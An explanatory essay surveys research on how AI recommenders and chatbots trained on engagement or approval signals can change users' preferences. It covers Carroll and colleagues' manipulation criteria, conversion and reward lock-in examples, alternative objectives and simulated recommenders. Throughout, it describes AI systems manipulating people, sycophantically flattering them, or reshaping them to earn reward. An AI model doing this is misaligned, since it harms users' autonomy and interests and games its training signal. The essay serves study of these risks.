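# How AI systems that model user psychology can shape preferences rather than merely satisfy them

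## What it means to shape a preference rather than satisfy it

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees on a platform. Companies tune both recommender systems and chatbots on records of how people respond to them, such as what people click, how long they watch, which answers they rate highly and whether they come back. A system can score well on these records by finding out what people want and supplying it, or by changing what people want so that they become easier to supply.

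An AI system can shape preferences without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that maximises engagement and ends up steering users into long video series, because people who have already spent hours on a series tend to keep watching whether or not they still enjoy it. Whether such a system has changed anyone's preferences or only exploited a habit depends on what a preference is.

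### Preferences, stated and revealed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Researchers who study recommender systems often use the word more loosely, and Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that it sometimes includes a user's beliefs and moods as well. It is more useful to define a preference narrowly, as a person's disposition to rank or choose one option over another. This definition separates preferences from beliefs, which are about what is true, from moods, which pass, and from single choices, which can come from hurry or good manners.

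Researchers study preferences through what people say when asked (stated preferences) or through what their choices imply (revealed preferences). In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without mentioning mental states. In the simplest version of this method, if a person picks X from a set of options that includes Y, the analyst concludes that they rank X at least as high as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about a dinner guest named Erna. Offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, she politely takes nothing, but when the basket also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Her first choice implies that she ranks taking nothing at least as high as taking the apple, and her second implies the reverse, even though she likes apples equally both times.

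People also misreport what they like when asked, and the wording of a question sways their answers. Stated preferences differ from behaviour in practice, too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an audit of a personalised news recommender (2026), compared what readers had told the service they liked with what they went on to read. The category a reader consumed most was among that reader's stated preferences in 77.22% of cases; in the rest, the reader had not named it. The audit had only current profiles and no dated record of edits, so its data cannot distinguish readers who never liked the listed topics from those who have since lost interest in them.

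That second possibility is a preference shift, which is a change in what a person prefers over time, whatever its cause. Philosophers separate shifts that run through beliefs from shifts in taste or values. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, though they want healthy teeth as much as ever. Someone who tires of one mustard and starts to like another has changed tastes without learning anything new about mustard. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion fit a model of stable tastes, in which only information, prices and income change. Their argument persuaded much of their profession, but it is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. Children outgrow their favourite activities, and it would be odd to insist that only their beliefs about those activities have changed.

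### What the training rewards

An engagement signal is behaviour that a company uses as a training target, such as clicks, time spent, message count or return visits. An approval signal is an explicit judgement used the same way, such as a thumbs-up or a paid rater's choice between two answers. Because people often approve of flattery, training on approval can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update trained partly on thumbs-up ratings.

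Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when higher reward follows it. The reward is a number computed from one of these signals. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action. A very simple policy might be to show a user a fourth comedy if they finished the last three.

A system's horizon is how far ahead its training counts reward. Suppose one clip gets ten minutes of viewing today and has no later effect, while another gets five minutes today and leads the user to watch two minutes more on each of the next ten days. A myopic system, which counts only the next step, chooses the first clip. A system whose horizon covers all eleven days chooses the second, which it scores at 25. The score is the same whether the clip introduced a new interest or started a compulsion.

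Platforms have looked to longer optimization horizons partly to get rid of clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but disappoints users later. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon also leaves room for slow influence that is harder to detect. But even with a short horizon, engineers who repeatedly retrain and adjust a system, keeping whichever version performs best, may select for long-term influence without ever writing it into the objective.

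A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about a particular user. It may be a written profile, a list of numbers summarising past clicks, or a pattern in a neural network's activations, which are the values the network computes while processing a message. Personalisation means adapting output to this information.

### One changed habit, five explanations

An invented viewer watches one programme an evening on a streaming service, picking a documentary 7 times in 10 in January and 3 times in 10 in June. The service's recommender has been updating throughout. An analyst who has only the record of picks could explain the change in at least five ways.

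A viewer's picks can change because the system has learned their taste better, even if the taste itself has stayed the same. Suppose a viewer has always ranked dry British comedies above documentaries, and documentaries above all other comedies. In January, the recommender finds a dry British comedy on only 3 evenings in 10, so the viewer watches documentaries on the other 7. By June, it finds one on 7 evenings in 10, so the viewer now watches mostly comedies.

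*The viewer discovered a taste.* *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to them. Enjoyment is u = α + x·β + ε, where x lists what the person consumed, β holds their true tastes, α is a known baseline and ε is random noise. The person estimates β from past experience, as a statistician would fit a line to data. If the viewer expects 7 units of enjoyment from a documentary and 5 from a comedy, but the true values are reversed, a few evenings of comedy will correct the estimate and the viewer will switch to comedies.

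The provider influences this even though β never changes. If it offers the viewer only double bills of one documentary and one comedy, the expected total is 12 and the actual total averages 12, so the viewer learns nothing. Della Lena and colleagues show that mixes of this kind can sustain a mistaken preference indefinitely, and that bundles built around already popular goods slow discovery. A platform can therefore keep a person's choices fixed, or let them change, without altering the underlying taste.

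Suppose a streaming service's licences lapse, and documentaries appear on a viewer's first screen 3 evenings in 10 instead of 7. The viewer still picks one whenever it appears, so she watches fewer documentaries even though her preference hasn't changed. A choice model can wrongly infer from this drop that she likes them less. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a way to check for this error by training the same model on choices made under two different patterns of exposure and comparing the preferences it infers. If they differ much, the model is treating the effects of exposure as preferences.

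*A belief changed.* The viewer read that a favourite documentary studio stages its scenes. The viewer still wants to watch true stories but no longer expects documentaries to provide them.

*The taste itself changed.* Months of quick, funny programmes have left the viewer impatient with slow ones. Documentaries now appeal less, even though they are as truthful and as easy to find as before, and the viewer knows them well.

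Some experiments would narrow this down. Restoring January's menu should bring back the old pattern if the system had merely learned more or the licences had lapsed. The pattern should not return after a discovery, a new belief or a new taste, because each leaves the viewer disposed to choose differently from the same options. All three therefore count as preference shifts in the broad sense. If the story about the studio was false, correcting it would undo the change of belief. Discovery and changed taste are the hardest pair to separate. The discovery model implies that enjoyment reported straight after a comedy should be steady on average from the first evening, whereas with an acquired taste it should climb. Few platforms publish such data. Ashton and Franklin note that when a system keeps retraining on its own users, it becomes difficult to know whether the system has learned about them,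 whether they have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that score well.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a week of celebrity clips urging people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by roughly 14% instead of falling, and a 3.6% gap remained in the eighth week after the campaign. A handful of videos appeared to have given people a lasting appetite for late-night viewing.

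To find out whether the recommendations or the users had changed, Luo and colleagues split the number of videos played into two factors, the number recommended and the share of those that users played. In the invented example, playing 7 of 70 recommended documentaries and playing 3 of 30 both give a share of 10%, which suggests that the recommendations changed. Playing 3 of 70 would suggest that the viewer had changed, or that the recommender had chosen worse documentaries. On the real platform, recommendations shifted most towards categories that fans of celebrity content already watched. The share that users played also rose, but across nearly all categories, with no significant link to celebrity content. The most likely explanation is that the clips revealed an interest the recommender had been under-serving, and that it changed people's feeds to match. Viewing of live streams, which the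 short-video recommender does not control, did not change significantly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a change in the users, such as a stronger general attachment to the platform.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing ones by four criteria.

- **Incentive.** Influencing the person would raise the reward that the system receives in training. In a causal diagram of the set-up, a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
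- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. This is a claim about patterns of behaviour and carries no suggestion of consciousness. One sign would be a system that adjusts its tactics so as to keep its influence when circumstances change.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account a person who knows and agrees is being persuaded, and a person who knows and does not agree is being coerced.
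- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Influence that meets all four criteria is manipulation on most accounts. Cases that lack one are harder to classify. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because a system may lack the data or the capacity to act on it. Even an untrained system could in principle do something manipulative by chance. There is no accepted way to measure intent. Covertness seems essential to Carroll and colleagues, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as familiar manipulative tactics that are hard not to notice. Ashton and Franklin also hold that people can be manipulated while aware of it.

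Harm is the most contentious of the four because judging it requires a baseline. Some researchers compare the shifts in a user's preferences with the "natural" shifts that would have occurred without the recommender. But the answer depends on whether the alternative is a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. A person's preferences may also change for the worse without any recommender.

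If all intentional influence counted as manipulation, harmful or not, a tutoring program would be manipulative for ordering mathematics exercises to change what pupils believe, even though that is its purpose. Preferences, too, often change as an ordinary part of growing older or because people want them to. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. They call such attitudes meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, and argue that only these can separate a welcome shift from an unwelcome one. The proposal is attractive, but they admit that a system could try to change the meta-preferences too.

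### Four steps from training signal to changed person

The claim that an AI system shapes its users' preferences contains four smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Incentive:** the training signal rewards influence over the user.
2. **User model:** the system represents something about the user's psychology.
3. **Adaptation:** the system changes its behaviour according to what it represents.
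4. **Lasting change:** people's preferences move, and stay moved.

Each step needs its own evidence. An analysis of the objective can establish an incentive without showing that any trained system responds to it. A researcher may find a user's age or mood encoded in a network's activations even if the network makes no use of that information. To demonstrate adaptation, an experimenter has to vary what the system can infer about the user, hold the request fixed, and see whether the output changes. Even a system that tailors every sentence may leave its users' preferences unchanged, so testing for a change in preferences requires a comparison group and a later measurement. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the evidence for a user model and for adaptation is good, but eight weeks of altered viewing does not show that preferences changed, because the feed had changed as well.

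A lasting shift in preferences, however well measured, does not show that a system modelled its users. A television channel that broadcasts the same comedies to everyone may change a nation's taste in programmes without any user model.

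## Why rewarding satisfaction can reward changing the user

The incentive is the only one of the four steps that a researcher can establish on paper, without a trained system or users. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made an informal case for this incentive in *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms typically aim to maximise the chance that a user clicks on what they see. An algorithm can do this by showing people things they like, but Russell argued that it does better if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then pick items the user is almost certain to click. He thought that people with extreme political views were especially predictable, and he attributed the resurgence of fascism partly to this effect.

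A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, quotes Russell's passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way. The writer doubts that existing systems did, because making people more predictable is hard and any gain from it could easily be lost in noise or look trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also notes that someone who discovers a YouTube channel will click on its later videos without having changed what they want.

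Russell and his critic disagree about the size of a gain that neither of them calculates. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, provides a way to calculate it. The gain depends on whether a changed user gives the system higher scores, and predictability plays no special part.

### A model in which the user can change

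Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model of a situation that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes, so using it to represent a person's preferences means assuming that those preferences never change either.

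A dynamic-reward Markov decision process drops this assumption. It has five parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the outside world.
- **Θ**, the cognitive states the person could be in. A single one is written θ.
- **A**, the actions open to the system.
- **T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)**, the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
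- **R(θ; s, a, s′)**, the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it moves the world from s to s′. There is one such function for every θ.

The system's action can alter, through T, the person who will score its next action. Because each θ has its own reward function, the model can also represent what people in one frame of mind think of events that happen while they are in another, such as a sober person's view of being handed the car keys when drunk.

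A person's cognitive state, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they score an action. Carroll and colleagues think that a new belief or a full stomach should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning from human feedback can distinguish such changes from changes in the reward function itself. A proof that a system gains by changing θ therefore applies to preferences only when the part of θ that changes is a preference.

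To add up a total, a designer has to decide whose scores count at each step. The **real-time objective** uses the person as they are at that step:

Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this, since every click comes from the user of that moment. The **initial objective** uses the person as they were at the start, all the way through:

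Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

This resembles a system whose developers find out once what someone wants and then train on that record. Even if the designer made θ part of the ordinary state and kept a single reward function, they would still have to decide which θ to use to score each step. The natural choice is the current θ, which gives the real-time objective again.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

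At every step, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy material or do nothing. The material makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the recommender does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

The natural Bob scores being influenced at −100 and being left alone at +10, while the converted Bob scores them at +100 and −100. (The scores for being left alone come from another story in the paper's appendix, about a personal trainer, that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.) Each Bob's scores also apply to times when he is in the other state. For example, the natural Bob wants no conspiracy videos even if he later comes to enjoy them.

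Under the real-time objective, the natural Bob scores the step that converts him, and the converted Bob scores every later step. Influencing Bob at all H steps therefore earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon (H) | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The recommender loses 110 on the step when it converts Bob, scoring −100 instead of +10. On every later step, it scores 90 more than it would have otherwise. Two later steps more than make up the loss, so influencing him gives a higher total score at any horizon longer than two steps. Policies that mix the two actions do no better.

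Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a change that cannot be undone. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, the real-time objective rewards making the change if the long-run average score per step is higher afterward than the best average available without it. Any one-off loss in score becomes negligible when spread over enough steps.

The horizon may have to be very long, though, so the forum writer's doubt may still be justified. Suppose the converted Bob scored each video at 11 instead of 100. The recommender would gain only 1 more per step than if it left him alone, and would need a horizon of 112 steps to get a higher total reward. If the converted Bob disliked the videos as much as the natural Bob does, changing him would never increase the total. The argument shows that an incentive to change users can exist in an ordinary-looking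 set-up. Its strength on a real platform depends on how easily people change and how much more they click afterwards, and both are assumptions in the model.

A defender of the real-time objective could argue that −100 is not low enough. If conversion is a disaster for Bob, he should give it a score that outweighs all the later enjoyment, and a still lower one for a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting scores in this way to strategic voting. If the natural Bob may change his scores to get the result he wants, the converted Bob may do the same, and each can keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's.

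In another example, the real-time objective favors influencing a person who would rather be left alone, both in her original state and in the altered state that the influence produces. In her original state she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her altered state she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because she scores everything higher in the altered state. The real-time objective adds the two sets of scores as if they were on one scale, and it is hard to see what would justify that when both versions of the person object to the result.

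### Locking in the starting point

The initial objective seems to fix this, because it counts only the original Bob's scores, so the recommender gains nothing by making him easier to please. The best policy is to leave the natural Bob alone, which gives a total of 100 over ten steps, compared with −1,000 for constant influence.

But suppose the recommender starts serving Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist. By his scores at that point, ten steps of influence earn 1,000 and ten steps of inaction earn −1,000, so the best policy is to keep showing him the videos. If he drifted back to his natural state and wanted the videos to stop, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term adapted from "value lock-in", in which whole societies become stuck with one set of values. Collecting fresh preferences from time to time may not help,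 because if Bob has been kept in the converted state, he will ask to stay there.

Their example of a therapy chatbot is more realistic. The developers learn what a user named Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot over long simulated conversations to satisfy those wants. The chatbot is likely to encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without the chatbot.

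In the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a human and a robot make soup together, the two objectives can lead the robot to opposite behavior. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who enjoys a job more the more they do it, and who at first cares only about delivering plates of soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves handling onions has three enjoyable moments per soup instead of one. Under the real-time objective, the robot does better by blocking the plates until the player gives up, starts on the onions and comes to like them. Under the initial objective, it does better by keeping the player away from onions, even when adding one to a pot on the way past would raise the team's score, because the player might come to like handling them.

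The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences it uses. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. By the ambitious Derek's scores, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek the poet scores every step at −10. The best policy would stay the same however low that score was.

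### What a shorter horizon fixes

A shorter horizon does remove some incentives. If a form of influence takes twenty steps to work, a system trained on ten-step episodes cannot carry it out during training. Other forms fit within the horizon, but the episode ends before they increase total reward, as with Bob when the horizon is two.

Carroll and colleagues model clickbait as a headline that earns more reward than honest news on the first step but leaves the reader disillusioned and less satisfied afterwards, so shortening the system's horizon does not help. A longer horizon does, but it may give the system time to discover how to make people addicted.

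Either shortening or lengthening the horizon may create an incentive to influence the user. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create the incentive.

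A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers intend. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time without planning ahead, but it learns its predictions from sessions that it ran itself, where watch time also depended on the videos it showed later. Each round of retraining measures how well the current policy does over a session, and the updated recommender picks whatever did best. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is a form of reinforcement learning and that, if the predictions are accurate enough, it settles on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. They add that real platforms filter and reorder their recommendations and that their users keep changing, so nobody knows how far the result applies to them.

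### Eight candidate objectives

If adjusting the horizon is not enough, a designer could try a different rule for whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The table gives the best policy under each rule for Bob (starting in his natural state), for Derek, and for a reader not yet disillusioned with clickbait.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
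| Real-time | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence ruled out | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
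| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One cognitive state that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible state of the person | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The final objective has some appeal, because people can often judge an experience more accurately once it is over. But for Bob it is worse than the real-time objective, because it uses his converted preferences to score even the step that converted him. The initial loss of 100 therefore disappears, and influencing him scores higher than not influencing him at a horizon of one.

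Scoring by natural shifts means using the cognitive states a person would have passed through if the system had done nothing. Carroll had earlier tested a version of this on simulated recommender users. This scoring lets people develop as they otherwise would, but gives the system no credit for helping them do better. It also doesn't protect Derek, whose natural course is to remain ambitious and unfulfilled. The constrained objective is stricter and forbids any departure from the natural course. A tutor or therapist built on it could hardly do its job, and in most of the examples the best policy is to do nothing.

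The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right cognitive state. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can ask a person in that condition what they want. Even using a well-chosen state can have effects like those in Derek's case, where the policy that the ambitious Derek scores highest turns him into someone else.

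Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that a policy score at least as well as doing nothing by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for any of these states without making it worse for another. In their example of it working, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Such agreement is rare. Bob's two selves, for example, disagree about everything, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

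Matching these objectives to real training methods takes some interpretation. Collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every answer and training for the total over a conversation would be close to the real-time objective, while training on a single rating at the end would be close to the final objective. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings rewards one response at a time, which makes it myopic if a step is a whole response. If a step is a single word or word fragment, the same method resembles the final objective, because the rater judges the response after reading all of it, when it may already have swayed them. Carroll and colleagues draw these parallels under generous assumptions, including that the system can work out the person's cognitive state from what it observes. Without those assumptions, the training target is an uncontrolled mixture of many people's states of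 mind, which would probably not remove the incentive to influence people but makes that incentive much harder to calculate.

"Incentive" is also broader here than in the causal definition that Carroll's earlier paper used. An objective creates an incentive to change the person if every best policy makes them develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. The change may be a side effect that contributes nothing to the score. For example, an objective that rewarded acting at random would count if random actions happened to change people.

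### The same numbers with a better ending

The personal trainer example has the same structure and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gets her exercising, and once energised, she scores further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Under the real-time objective, constant nudging again earns 100(H − 2) and scores highest at any horizon H above two.

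Many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. But the two cases are identical in the model, so any rule that uses only the scores and transitions must treat them alike. Under the real-time objective, the recommender converts Bob and the trainer nudges Diana, while under ParetoUD both users are left alone. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, since nudging someone who does not want it could be paternalistic.

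The model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and a fuller description would include it. For a single app, a designer can supply the missing judgement by hand. A trainer app could use the energised Diana's scores, and a news feed could use the natural Bob's. This is much harder for a general platform, where almost any recommendation might nudge someone towards a hobby, a holiday or a political party.

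Philosophers who write about nudging have run into the same difficulty. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. By the scores alone, Diana's nudges pass this test, but so does Bob's conversion. Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge might work by manipulating that later judgement, and suggested asking whether people approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues present their desirability requirement as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test. By the scores alone, Bob's conversion and Diana's workout both fail this requirement.

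### Asking people what they want to want

Meta-preferences could supply some of the missing information. Ashton and Franklin point out that someone may dislike exercise and also dislike that about themselves. If Diana is like this, she has a reason to welcome the trainer even while she resents the nudge. The natural Bob, by contrast, has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Their meta-preferences distinguish the two cases, although the model's scores are all unchanged.

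Ashton and Franklin add that people care about how their preferences change as well as what they change into. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by going to performances, but not by having a recommender quietly remove everything else. They suggest that a system that could predict a recommendation's effect should ask permission before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A system could also tell users which preferences it has inferred. Someone identified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then confirm this or tell the system to ignore it.

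Consent of this kind depends on an accurate forecast, because a recommender that cannot predict how a month of videos will change someone cannot tell them what they are agreeing to. The answer may also depend on when the person is asked. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change even that wish, and a converted Bob may be proud of his conversion. The economist David George argued in 2001 that second-order preferences can still serve as a standard as long as they do not shift in step with first-order ones. Whether a recommender can change both at once is an empirical question.

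Carroll and colleagues concede that their model cannot directly express meta-preferences. Its reward functions score the system's actions, so a person's wish about their own future preferences is reflected only if it affects those scores. They suggest letting people score changes from one cognitive state to another, but do not work out how.

### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so that the task is to govern the influence. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction in most realistic situations. In their framework, the system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within constraints on how it may change the person. One constraint, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under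 a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀),

where d is some measure of distance. The gap Δ(t) may never exceed a set maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a budget B. The baseline can be minimal intervention, or in education it can be what a human tutor would have done.

Suppose a person's liking for conspiracy videos runs from 0 to 100, and a recommender raises it 5 points above the baseline. If the budget is 50 and the system checks once a week, a shift that stays at 5 points uses up the budget in ten weeks. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a passing one of the same size. That seems right for Bob, but it would also count against a tutor who left a pupil with a permanent love of algebra, unless the baseline tutor would have done the same. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum gap to limit how fast people change, but as written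 it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any moment, so it allows a sudden jump within that distance. And because the formula compares averages, a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme could register no gap.

A limit on how far preferences may move cannot distinguish Bob from Diana, because their preferences move equally far. Some of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints might distinguish them. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, and one constraint forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that preferences depend on. That would rule out converting Bob with false conspiracy theories but would not restrict Diana's trainer. Another constraint requires people to endorse how things have gone, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The converted Bob would easily satisfy it, for the same reason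 that the final objective fails in his case.

Kanwal and Tran only sketch the framework. They leave open how to measure distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use, and they report no experiments. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works poorly where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For a compulsive gambler, the baseline may be another year of gambling. An assistant that helped the gambler lose the desire to gamble would move them away from that baseline, so their recovery would count against its budget.

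## Simulated recommenders that make users easier to please

Researchers have used simulated users to test whether a learning algorithm will learn to change people when its objective rewards doing so. They use simulations because trying to manipulate real people would be unethical, and because they can read a simulated user's preferences directly, unlike a real person's.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of forecasting how a recommender will change its users' preferences and penalising it for the change. Its simulation assumes that predictable users are worth more to the system, a claim from *Human Compatible* by Russell, who co-authored the paper.

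### Users on a circle

Each simulated user has a preference vector u, and each item of content has a vector x. Both vectors are two-dimensional and have length one, so a preference is a direction on a circle. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product u·x, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Each step of the simulation runs as follows:

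1. The recommender offers a slate, which is a mix of items, based on past slates and choices.
2. The user picks an item. The probability of each pick is proportional to the item's share of the slate times e^(β u·x), where β sets how consistently the user picks what they like.
3. The user comes to expect that future slates will look like the commonest items in this one.
4. The user's internal state updates. They tend to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed more engaging, while trying to keep what they enjoy now.

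The last rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes.

All the users start near 130°. β peaks at two places on the circle, reaching 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Suppose half of a slate matches the user's preferences perfectly (engagement 1) and half is unrelated to them (engagement 0). A user with a β of 1 picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks one 98% of the time. The recommender therefore gains by moving people towards 270°, even though nobody there likes matching content any more than they did before.

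A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon learned to move users' preferences away from where they started and concentrate them in one region of the circle. A myopic recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly. With a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards 80° instead.

The myopic recommender still changed the simulated users' preferences because these users adapt to whatever feed they have come to expect. A drift towards preferences that suit the platform is therefore weak evidence that the system was trained to cause that drift.

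### Forecasting the effect of a recommender before launch

A real platform can record slates and choices but not u. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 ten-step histories under a mixture of recommenders and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for each preference the user might have next. The choice formula from step 2 turns those probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the picks in the data, so it doesn't require data on anyone's true preferences.

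The program runs a loop to forecast the effect of a recommender that the platform has not yet deployed. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a slate, and the program draws a likely choice and adds it to the history. The program repeats this many times and averages the results to get a forecast for the whole population.

The network's estimates were almost as accurate as exact calculations using the true rules. The network also correctly predicted how preferences would drift under the random recommender, which had not produced any of the training data. This was a fairly easy test, though, because in half the training histories the recommender had shown the random mix 80% of the time.

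Carroll and colleagues also gave the network the choice formula, which no platform knows for its real users. They consider this kind of assumption almost necessary, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. The estimates became only a little worse when the formula was somewhat inaccurate, but they worsened further as its inaccuracy increased.

### Measuring distance from a natural shift

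Predicting how far preferences will shift is not enough to judge whether the shift is worrying. Carroll and colleagues list a few shifts that they consider safe and flag whatever departs from them, which avoids having to define a bad shift. Ideally, the safe shift would be the one a person would undergo if they could see all content and had time to take it in. Since nobody can observe that, the researchers instead use the shift that occurs under a random recommender, which they call the natural preference shift.

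The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user picked at step t, uₜ is their preference vector at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the one they would have had after a safe shift. D is the extra engagement that the recommender gets from having changed the user.

A hypothetical viewer has two interests, cooking and politics, and preferences that start at (0.8, 0.6). A cooking video is (1, 0) and a politics video is (0, 1). The viewer's preferences would not change under a random feed, but a recommender instead offers only politics videos for four evenings.

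| Evening | Preferences (cooking, politics) | Engagement | Engagement under natural preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 3.36 | 2.40 | 0.96 |

Four evenings of cooking videos that left the viewer unchanged would score 4 × 0.8 = 3.20 on engagement, with a distance of zero. Politics scores higher on engagement alone, 3.36 to 3.20, but cooking scores higher once the distance is subtracted, 3.20 to 2.40. The 2.40 is what the politics videos would have scored if the viewer had not been changed.

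The measure misses some shifts. If the viewer's preferences shifted from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) while the videos were half cooking and half politics, engagement would be the same under both sets of preferences and D would be zero. If the same shift happened while the viewer watched cooking videos, D would be negative, and the recommender would get credit for making the viewer enjoy them less. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could replace theirs.

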